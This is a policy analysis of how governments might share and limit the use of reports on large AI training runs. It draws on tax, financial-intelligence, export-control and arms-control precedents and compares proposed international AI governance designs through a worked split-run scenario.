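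The OECD's reason concerns accuracy as much as secrecy. The reports show totals for each country, but not individual transactions or which subsidiary bears which risks. A tax bill based on them alone would probably rest on wrong assumptions, and two countries might tax the same profit. The argument also applies to a FLOP total, which can give officials a reason to ask about a model but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

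A government that breaks the rule must disclose the breach. If it has already adjusted a company's taxable income in the forbidden way, it must give up the adjustment when the two countries' tax authorities negotiate over the case. The other country may also suspend its reports after consultation. Having to give up the adjustment is probably the best deterrent because it removes the gain from misuse, whereas suspending reports also makes the exchange less useful.

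The rule is much weaker against indirect use. The OECD allows a tax authority to use a report as the basis for questions on any tax matter during an audit, even one unrelated to the risks the report revealed. The OECD tries to control this through peer reviews and a checklist that covers written policies, staff training and limits on access. The guidance was written before the first exchange, so it describes how the penalties should work but is not evidence that they work in practice.

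Tax Research UK's *The OECD attaches almost impossible conditions to country-by-country reporting* (2015) argued that the conditions were too strict. Countries receive no reports until they have the required safeguards, which are hardest to set up for poor countries with small tax offices. A 2021 EU directive requires large corporate groups to publish some of the same figures, which anyone may then use for any purpose. The limits on use apply to information a government receives through the exchange, but another law can make the same information public.

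### When silence means yes

Banks report suspicious payments to a national financial intelligence unit, which analyses the reports and passes useful results to the police or prosecutors. The Egmont Group is a network of 186 such units. Its main safeguard is originator consent, which means a unit that receives information must get the supplying unit's agreement before passing it on or putting it to a new use.

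The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) allows a recipient to use information "only for the purpose for which the information was sought out or provided". Anything beyond that needs prior authorisation. If the police can search a unit's database directly, the unit must store foreign information so that the police see only what the sender has agreed to. A sender may also refuse to supply information to a unit that cannot protect it. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act similarly requires a confidentiality arrangement before information is shared.

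Since 2022, a unit that names the intended authorities in its request may assume consent to pass them the answer unless the sender explicitly refuses. The sender should refuse only on certain grounds, such as harm to a criminal investigation or a conflict with basic principles of its national law, and should explain why. The heads of the units made this change after a project on obstacles to exchange. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange* counted 22,538 exchanges among 164 units in 2017, or about 137 per unit, and discussing each one separately would take analysts a lot of time.

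The Egmont Group (2025) tells financial intelligence units to avoid "fishing expeditions" and ask only for what they need. A unit that breaks the group's principles can lose access to other units' information. In 2017 the group suspended Nigeria's unit after repeated concerns about how it protected confidential information and how independent it was from the country's anti-corruption police. The group lifted the suspension the following year, after Nigeria passed a law giving the unit more independence. Units need one another's information, so the threat of suspension gives them some reason to follow the principles.

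Routine work still pushes units to share more. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange* reports that the group's next strategic plan could mandate a more systematic exchange. Each unit could still refuse consent, but a unit that has to justify every refusal will probably refuse less often. Governments exchanging only a few hundred training-run reports a year could manage the stricter default of treating silence as refusal.

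### Export controls and national discretion

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. During the Cold War, members of its predecessor, CoCom, could block one another's exports of embargoed goods. The new group dropped that power in 1996. Its founding text makes the decision to allow or deny a transfer "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

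Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of goods to control and tell one another about certain licences they have refused. If Germany refuses to license a machine tool, for example, another member may still sell one to the same buyer. For the more sensitive goods, it should then inform the rest of the group. This exposes the undercutting and may embarrass the seller, but nobody can stop the sale. In the group's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), a paper on dangerous build-ups of weapons states that it is non-binding and that licensing remains under national control.

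The rule of national discretion has kept authority away from the group and its small secretariat. It does little to restrict how members use the information, since they share it to help with their own licensing decisions. A compute exchange that copied only this rule would leave every government free to use foreign training-run reports in its export controls.

### Secrets inside the chemical weapons inspectorate

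The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants, where they might see valuable production methods. Its Confidentiality Annex therefore regulates how inspectors and other staff handle information. A state may designate what it supplies as confidential, and the director-general must protect other information if its release could cause harm. Staff may share confidential information only on a "need-to-know basis". They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a commission of representatives from member states can hear disputes about breaches.

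During an inspection, a state may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, but it must still give inspectors enough access to show that it is complying. At a data centre, for example, the state might let inspectors count chips but cover the screens that show a developer's code.

The annex did not prevent a serious leak in 2019, when internal documents about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. They included an engineering assessment that conflicted with the inspectorate's official findings. An investigation concluded in 2020 that two former officials had breached confidentiality, but by then Russia and Syria had used the documents to attack the official findings. Secrecy rules can also protect an office from embarrassment. People who thought the inspectorate had suppressed a legitimate disagreement saw the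 leakers as whistleblowers.

Outsiders have also tried to gain access. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them near the inspectorate's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for hacking its wireless network. Some governments do not fully trust the system. When the United States ratified the convention, the Senate insisted that no sample from an American site leave the country for analysis. A similar rule for compute would keep model weights in the country where they were trained, which would make it much harder to determine whether two records come from the same training run.

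### A clause that denies power

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. During the negotiations, critics in several countries claimed that the organisation would be able to impose lockdowns. The negotiators responded with a clause that denies the WHO secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies. The clause lists the measures people feared, including travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns.

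The WHO had no power to order lockdowns before the agreement, so the clause serves to prevent a future director-general from claiming that a general duty to cooperate implies such a power. The dispute over the International Atomic Energy Agency's unused powers showed that this risk is real. But the clause does not limit the WHO's influence through advice or release governments from duties they accept elsewhere in the agreement.

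The clause had limited success as reassurance. The United States, which had announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, left a year later. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, so nobody has yet tested the clause in a pandemic. For compute, a similar clause could deny the office any power to order a government or company to start, change or halt a training run. It would be easy to include, but it would not stop a list of unresolved discrepancies from making a government look negligent.

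### What it costs to stop an office growing

All these limits last only as long as governments keep them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, leaves open whether such a body should decide by consensus or simple majority and how it should update its mandate.

Requiring consensus lets any member block an extension it opposes, but it also makes outdated rules harder to change. Members of the Egmont Group did not amend their 2013 principles until 2022, almost nine years later. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a compute threshold left unchanged for that long would end up almost 20,000 times too high.

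The Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia, has struggled to update its export control lists since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several members, including the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, have instead added advanced chipmaking or quantum technology to their own lists. They could do this because members set their own controls, but companies now face lists that differ between countries.

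The test-ban treaty handles this better by making some rules easier to change than others. A single negative vote can block an amendment to the treaty itself. Administrative and technical changes to the protocol can take effect if no state objects within 90 days of the Executive Council's recommendation. If a state does object, the full conference of members decides. The secretariat needs only the council's approval to revise the operating manuals. A compute agreement could similarly require consensus for new uses of the data and let a council set the threshold.

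Governments could avoid that vote by writing a formula into the agreement, such as dividing the threshold by three every year. After three years it would fall from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms had improved by a factor of two a year, the threshold should be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rule would cover companies it wasn't meant to cover. If they had improved by a factor of six a year, the threshold should be 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the rule would miss many models. A formula would prevent staff from choosing the threshold, but it would also make a wrong forecast harder to correct.

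Expiry dates force governments to decide whether they still want an office. They also let an exchange lapse when relations are bad, which may be when it is most useful. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, required the two countries to exchange data on their missiles and bombers. Russia stopped taking part in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Expiry also doesn't guarantee that an office's role will shrink. When the Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired in 2002 after 50 years, the wider European Community took over its work.

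Governments can also limit an office through its budget. Under the test-ban treaty, the Executive Council reviews the budget before members vote on it, and the secretariat must account for the cost of each monitoring facility, which makes it hard to start new activities unnoticed. The treaty also limits the secretariat's head to two four-year terms. But budget control gives the biggest contributors extra influence. In 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the chemical weapons inspectorate's budget, threatened to withhold money unless its director-general, José Bustani, left. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

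Another option is to staff the office with seconded officials, whom governments lend for a few years. They return to careers at home, so they have less reason to enlarge the office, but they take their experience with them when they leave. They may also be more loyal to their own governments than to the office. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on seconded staff, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's monitoring work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The commission's successor employed inspectors directly, and the test-ban treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government. These arrangements protect the data better but give the office a permanent workforce with its own interests.

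Withdrawal is the last safeguard for a government that thinks an office has gone too far. The test-ban treaty would allow it on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened a state's supreme interests. A large member can also threaten to leave to get its way. A state that leaves has already seen the other members' data. An agreement on compute would therefore need to require it to delete the data, though the other members would have little chance of checking that it had.

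### An illustrative set of rules

The following illustrative rules draw on the agreements above and are not taken from any existing proposal. They assume that governments exchange the five fields needed to match parts of a training run: developer, run identifier, dates, FLOP and site.

1. Governments may use one another's reports to match parts of a run, check declared totals, compile statistics and put questions to the government that supplied the report.
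2. They may not use them in decisions on fines, prosecutions, export licences or trade restrictions, or as a lead for such decisions.
3. Any other use, or any new recipient, needs the written consent of the government that supplied the report. No answer within 30 days means no.
4. The office publishes discrepancies to members with their margins of error. It does not declare violations, and it has no power to order a government or company to do anything.
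5. Only named officials may open a report. The office keeps a record of who does, and the secrecy duty lasts for five years after they leave.
6. A government that breaks these rules must disclose the breach and reverse any decision it based on the report. After consultation, the supplier may suspend its reports to that government.
7. If a government restricts exports to a company within a year of receiving a report on it, it must show an independent reviewer that it had enough other evidence.
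8. New fields and new uses need consensus. A council may revise the reporting floor once a year by a two-thirds vote, and no single revision may change it by more than a factor of ten.
9. The agreement ends after six years unless members renew it. A member may leave on six months' notice and must delete the reports it has received.

### The export office asks for the file

Suppose Country C makes AI chips and controls their export. Country D sends it a report that Company Y used 2 × 10^26 FLOP between 1 March and 29 May, a period of 90 days. Country C's export office has licensed only 20,000 chips to the data centres that Company Y uses. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second at 40 per cent utilisation, the run needed:

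N = 2 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 64,000 chips

The other 44,000 chips may have been smuggled, or they may be older stock, chips from another supplier, or faster chips that the calculation counts as several slower ones.

If Country C's export office refuses the next licence and cites the report, Country C has broken the second rule and must reverse the refusal. A careful official would not cite the report. An analyst who had lawfully opened it could mention the discrepancy to a colleague in conversation, leaving no record. The export office could then use its own legal powers to demand customer records from the chip supplier and base its refusal on those.

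The seventh rule is meant for this situation. The reviewer would ask when and why Country C requested the records. If the request came two weeks after the report arrived, Country C would have to explain the timing. It might claim to have an intelligence source it could not reveal, and the reviewer would have to accept its word or find against it on weak evidence. Large chip exporters might well refuse to sign an agreement with such a rule.

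Country C could also reasonably object that, if the chips were smuggled, a rule meant to protect honest reporting would protect a smuggler. Country C could ask Country D for consent under the third rule, and Country D might agree to keep its access to new chips. But if Country D expects its companies to lose their supplies because of its reports, it has a reason to send false reports or none.

Governments could make this misuse harder by sharing less. Replacing the site's name with a code would not help much, because the total and the dates are enough to estimate the number of chips. Removing the dates would remove the suspicion, since 20,000 chips could have done the same work in about 290 days, but officials could then not check whether one part of a split run followed another. Encrypted matching would give Country C an answer without showing it the record. *Enhanced Exchange of Information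 in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) describes how some financial investigators already exchange filters instead of open lists of names.

Once Country C has the full record, the main deterrent to misusing it is the threat of suspension from the exchange. That threat works among financial intelligence units because they all need foreign information. It would work less well against the United States, because other governments would lose more than it would if the exchange broke down.

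## Which decisions stay national under each proposed design

Limits on the use of shared data do not settle who may act once two governments know that a company has split a training run. Governments must assign at least eight decisions. Four are how to set compute thresholds and counting rules, whether to exempt military work, whether to admit inspectors, and whether a company or a state has broken the rules. Four more are whether to license or halt a run, whether to allow the model's release, who may buy chips, and how to punish offenders.

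Proposals differ in how many of these decisions they leave to national governments. A simple exchange of reports leaves them all national. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states whose regulators meet common standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar agency, backed by control over chip imports. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) calls for binding rules only on extreme risks. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap the size of training runs everywhere.

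| Decision | Exchange only | Certification of states | Narrow binding core | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds and counting rules | Each state | International organisation sets the minimum | Treaty sets them; a UN panel reviews the threshold | Treaty sets them; the US and China must both accept lasting changes |
| Exempt military work | Each state | Each state | Unclear, since the core covers military misuse | Nobody; the limits include governments' own runs |
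| Admit inspectors | Each state | Each state, though Belfield's agency might inspect large data centres | Not assigned | Treaty requires them at monitored sites |
| Declare a breach | Each state, under its own law | International organisation, against a state | Not assigned | Treaty presumes the worst of an unauthorised run above a limit |
| License or halt a run | Each state | Each state, to common standards | Common rules above the threshold, each state below it | US and Chinese inspectors approve; a technical body can pause |
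| Allow release | Each state | Each state, to common standards | Common rules above the threshold, each state below it | Each state, within limits kept by the technical body |
| Control chip exports | Each exporting state | Exporting states, guided by certification | Each exporting state | Treaty denies supplies to non-members |
| Punish | Each state | States punish companies and restrict trade with uncertified states | Not assigned | Member states, from sanctions to disruption |

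### The split run with 19 days to go

Company X's training run shows what these differences would mean in practice. The company has its headquarters in Country A, where it used 6 × 10^25 FLOP. On 30 April it moved the unfinished model to Country B for another 60 days and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that both governments exchange records while runs are still in progress, and that hashes of the weights show the two parts to be one run. The total passes 10^26 FLOP, the legal threshold in both countries, after this many days in Country B:

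60 × (10^26 − 6 × 10^25) ÷ (7 × 10^25) ≈ 34 days

That is 3 June. The records match on the morning of 10 June, and an alert goes to both governments. By then the run has used a total of about 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP and has 19 days left.

### Exchange only

Under a plain exchange, the office tells both governments the combined total and its margin of error, and has no further role. Trager's call for a reporting regime at the Seoul summit came close to this, because he wanted the reports to help governments enforce their own rules.

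Other writers treat an exchange as a first stage. Belfield expects governments' AI testing institutes to want to share details such as the date a company plans to start training. He also thinks existing structures will create their own pressure to close loopholes and align standards, much as Haas expected of the Coal and Steel Community. The draft treaty, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes with a plan to begin with transparency and add restrictions in stages.

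On 10 June, Country A can tell Company X that its model is above the threshold and apply whatever duties its law sets for such models. If the law resembles California's SB 53, the company must publish a safety framework, and officials can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation but cannot use the law to stop the run.

Country B has the chips, so it can more easily stop the run, if its law allows this. It may not want to, because the data centre is a large customer of its power company and has broken no local rule. The two governments may well disagree, and the exchange gives neither a way to overrule the other.

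### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would check whether a country's laws and regulators meet common minimum standards. It would normally leave the oversight of companies to those regulators. They borrow the idea from civil aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

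In their sample standards, each country would issue three kinds of licence:

- for developing and deploying any model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP
- for companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute
- for data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 chips

A licensed data centre could rent chips only to licensed companies for licensed projects. National regulators would examine a project before it began and control access to the finished model. Licensing, halting and release would therefore remain national decisions, but a government that was too lenient could lose its certificate.

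Other members would then refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from that country, and could also refuse to sell it chips. Trager and colleagues consider requiring countries to impose these trade restrictions in order to be certified. Each government would then have to enforce the rules against others to keep its own access, so it could not leave enforcement to other governments. They concede that if an important market left, others might follow, and the scheme could shrink to a voluntary one or collapse.

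Splitting the run would not have let Company X avoid licensing under these standards, because each part is at least 60 times the licensing threshold. Both regulators should have examined the project beforehand, and the data centres should have reported it. On 10 June the international organisation would ask Country B how its regulator missed the other half. It would not contact Company X unless Country B had asked it to monitor companies, a service meant for states without expert regulators.

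If Country B halts the run, it has a good case for keeping its certificate. If it does nothing, a review of its regulator would probably take months, and Company X would have its model long before any trade restriction began.

Belfield's International AI Agency would follow the IAEA more closely. It would monitor companies and computing clusters as well as set standards, and might eventually send inspectors to the largest data centres. He describes the difference between the two bodies as a matter of degree. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would sanction states that had not met the agency's standards by not exporting large quantities of the newest AI chips to them.

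Belfield expects the threat of losing chip imports to work because chips go out of date too quickly for stockpiling to help much. For the same reason, the sanction works slowly. Country B's 34,000 chips would keep running, and Company X would lose out when its competitors elsewhere received the next generation. The threat gives a government a strong reason to pass good laws in advance, but it is a poor way to stop a training run that has 19 days left.

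Membership is another difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while still giving other states a voice. That might attract the leading powers, but it would also give them more influence over the standards the organisation uses to judge them.

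### Binding rules for extreme risks only

Stauffacher's paper, which the ICT4Peace Foundation published in Geneva in July 2026, argues that governments should stop trying to regulate AI as a whole. Binding rules would cover the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm and the loss of human control over the most advanced systems. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods, model documentation and common formats for incident reports. They would keep full discretion over everything else, such as content rules, data policy and how companies may use AI domestically.

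Stauffacher takes the structure from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on tougher standards, including extra capital, for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and left most other banking rules to individual countries. They identified these banks by combining measures such as size with judgements about how hard each would be to replace. Stauffacher would similarly apply the binding rules to models that pass a compute threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and also show abilities well beyond those of earlier models.

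The banking precedent is less binding than the rules he wants. The Basel Committee's standards for large banks have legal force only where national authorities adopt them. The committee's history does support his narrower point that governments will accept heavy common standards for a short list of companies if the rest of the industry stays under national control.

Stauffacher would have the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review the threshold at fixed intervals. The General Assembly created this panel in 2025 to write reports that inform policy without prescribing it, and limited its work to non-military uses. The panel could advise on how far algorithms have improved, but member states would probably still have to approve a new threshold. His three layers leave open who would inspect, declare a breach or punish one, and negotiators would find these questions the hardest.

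The alert about Company X might not trigger the binding rules. If states had set the threshold at 10^27 FLOP, even the finished run would reach only 13 per cent of it. At 10^26 FLOP, the run would be large enough, but Company X could argue that nobody has demonstrated any unusual ability in an unfinished model. Officials could ask to test a saved copy of the model. Otherwise they would have to wait until training ended, so the rules would affect the model's release more than its training.

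### A cap on training

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI development above an agreed amount of compute, with talks on an agency to enforce the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the institutions in much more detail. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to develop it safely. It has separate rules for three sizes of training run:

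| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, with its code and data, and inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition's technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |

Further training of a model that existed before the treaty has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. The treaty therefore settles a question on which other proposals differ. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement over whether a threshold should count only the initial training or also compute spent on improving and running the model afterwards.

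Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 such chips perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but almost five years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore avoid reporting a run, but would find it very hard to train a banned model.

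An Executive Council would govern the treaty, starting with the United States and China as its only members, though it could add others. Both countries would have to agree to anything the council adopted, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The technical body could pause a training run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

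The approval rule restricts national decisions more than any rule in the other designs. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each government could therefore block such runs in the other country. For example, China could stop an American company from starting one in Texas.

Other countries would give up even more, because they would accept the ban and the inspectors without a vote on the council. They would be delegating decisions without pooling them. The draft treaty justifies this on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and allows the rules to change quickly. Its accompanying paper acknowledges that the plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create openings for authoritarian abuse, but says that letting a private company build superintelligence would be more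 dangerous.

On 10 June, Company X's run stands at 108 times the limit. Country B must report it to the technical body and halt it, and the run may resume only with that body's approval. The treaty presumes that an unauthorised run above a limit is aimed at superintelligence, so saying that it only wanted a better chatbot would not help Company X. If Country B refused to act, other members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt the project themselves.

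Such an alert would also embarrass the inspectors, because clusters of 29,000 and 34,000 chips should have been under constant monitoring from the start.

### If the run turns out to be military

Suppose Country B responds to the alert by saying its defence ministry ordered the second part of the run. Under a plain exchange, Country B could declare the site exempt and stop sending records. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence work, because they expect agreement on such systems to take longer. Under their design, Country B would only have to show that the ministry, not Company X, was in charge.

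Laws already contain many such exemptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exclusions like the AI Act's exemption for military systems recur across the jurisdictions it covers. The paper leaves defence out of its count because governments often do not publish their defence rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist.

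Civilian and military computing are also becoming harder to separate. Stauffacher describes how armed forces have begun to rely on commercial cloud companies, making ordinary data centres part of military operations. A government could exempt a shared data centre because one of its customers is military.

The training cap covers governments' own runs, and its article lists no military exception. This closes the loophole such an exception would create, but large military powers may find this provision the hardest to accept.

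### What EU countries have already handed over

EU members have transferred several of these decisions for models on their common market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, rather than national regulators, has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through its interface or source code. If the evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model.

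A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can also change the 10^25 FLOP threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. A single government cannot block the change, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object. This is both delegation, because the Commission takes the decision, and pooling, because governments can overrule it only by a joint vote.

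If Company X intended to sell its model in the EU, it should have notified the Commission long before 10 June, because its training run, at 10^24 FLOP a day, passed the European threshold after ten days. The Commission could keep the model off the EU market and fine the company for failing to notify it. But the Act gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run, and little power over a company that never offers its model in Europe.

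National security remains outside the arrangement. The EU's founding treaties leave it to each member state, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. French officials can therefore decide how to control a model built only for the French army.

In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, partly to protect their own developers, before accepting a compromise. Agreeing on the transfer was still easier than it would be worldwide. The countries already shared a market and a court, and the Commission had fined large companies under competition law for decades. Most member states also had no developer near the threshold, so they mainly gave up power over American companies.

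### Where governments stand

The United States opposes any arrangement that would give an international body authority over AI. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, and that September a White House adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, and that the United States would not allow it (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He also said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management.

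This would rule out the training cap and probably any organisation that graded American regulators. A limited exchange might still be possible, since the United States has agreed in principle to an incident channel with China. The United States also accepts some cross-border control, since its own chip rules already affect which customers foreign data centres can serve.

China wants international AI institutions and would like to host one. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that on 1 November 2025 Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which could set governance rules and might have its headquarters in Shanghai. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* adds that the summit's joint declaration, unlike the previous year's, did not mention multilateralism. Analysts saw this as a sign of American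 influence, although Trump had left before the leaders met.

Xi again called for shared rules and technical standards on 17 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In Shenzhen, he appealed to Trump to coordinate on AI safety, but the official Chinese account of the appeal described no mechanism for doing so.

Governments can coordinate in this sense without slowing development. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for new AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government with those targets has little reason to accept a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, which existing Chinese models already exceed. By the draft treaty's estimate, training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

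Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have large data centres but no advanced chip industry, would resent losing access to chips if their regulations fell short. He acknowledges that critics could call his agreement unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not.

For many countries without large data centres, getting access to AI is more urgent than regulating training runs. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take part in none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. He argues that they will reject binding rules if the leading states appear to be blocking others from advancing in AI as they did. He proposes offering open models, regional computing centres and development money in the same agreement as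 the restrictions.

He also gives a security reason for wanting computing capacity closer to home. He writes that when attackers struck data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, banking, payments and transport failed in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A government that experienced this might care more about where its banks' servers are than about who licenses a training run.

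### Chips, data and the value of a formal right

A government with the right to decide may still have little real choice if another state controls the chips it needs. Under a plain exchange, Country B alone decides whether its data centre may continue Company X's run. But if the 34,000 chips came from an American supplier, the US government could threaten to block the next delivery, and Country B might halt the run even though no treaty required it to.

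Supporters of certification can reply that this dependence already exists and that an agreement would at least make the conditions predictable. Belfield makes this argument about China, which export controls cut off from advanced chips regardless of its safety rules. Under his scheme, China could regain access by meeting verifiable standards. The argument holds only if exporting governments also bind themselves. Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, so an exporter could still refuse to sell to Country B even if Country B met every standard.

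A formal right still has some practical value while the chips are on national territory. Chips already installed need no further permission from their supplier, and only Country B's officials can lawfully switch them off. Belfield discusses a technology that could change this. Each chip would slow down or stop unless a small processor on it had a regularly renewed digital certificate. Whoever issued the certificates could halt Company X's run from abroad, even if Country B had kept the legal right to decide.

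Control over information has a similar effect on thresholds. A sensible threshold depends on how efficient the best algorithms are, which the leading states may want to keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons. Other governments could still reject the standard, but they would have little basis for judging it. As a partial answer, Trager and colleagues note that regulators who know a model's training compute and test results can estimate algorithmic efficiency without seeing the algorithm. Countries that receive full reports would therefore be better able to dispute a recommended standard.

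### Exchange without consequences

Another objection is that an exchange changes nothing if no penalty follows. Company X could finish its model on 28 June even though two governments had known for 19 days that the run was above their thresholds. Methods for detecting hidden violations do not prevent open ones, as noted in the paper accompanying the draft treaty.

National law is part of the answer because it can supply the consequences. Country A's law already imposed duties on training runs of this size, and the alert lets the government apply them. This works well when at least one of the governments has a suitable law and is willing to use it, but it doesn't help if Company X moves its headquarters to a country with no such law and trains its next model there.

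Third countries could respond to an alert about a model by refusing to sell chips to the country concerned or by closing their markets to the model. But an agreement that limited the reports to technical uses would prevent them from basing either measure on an alert. Such limits make governments more willing to report but make the reports less useful against a government that ignores them.

Negotiators could reduce this conflict by penalizing a government for failing to answer an alert instead of for the figures in a report. Country B might have ten days to answer. If it didn't, the office could announce that fact without revealing the company, the site or the total, and other members could restrict trade on that ground alone. Country B could avoid the penalty by sending a poor explanation on time, so someone would still have to judge whether an answer was good enough.
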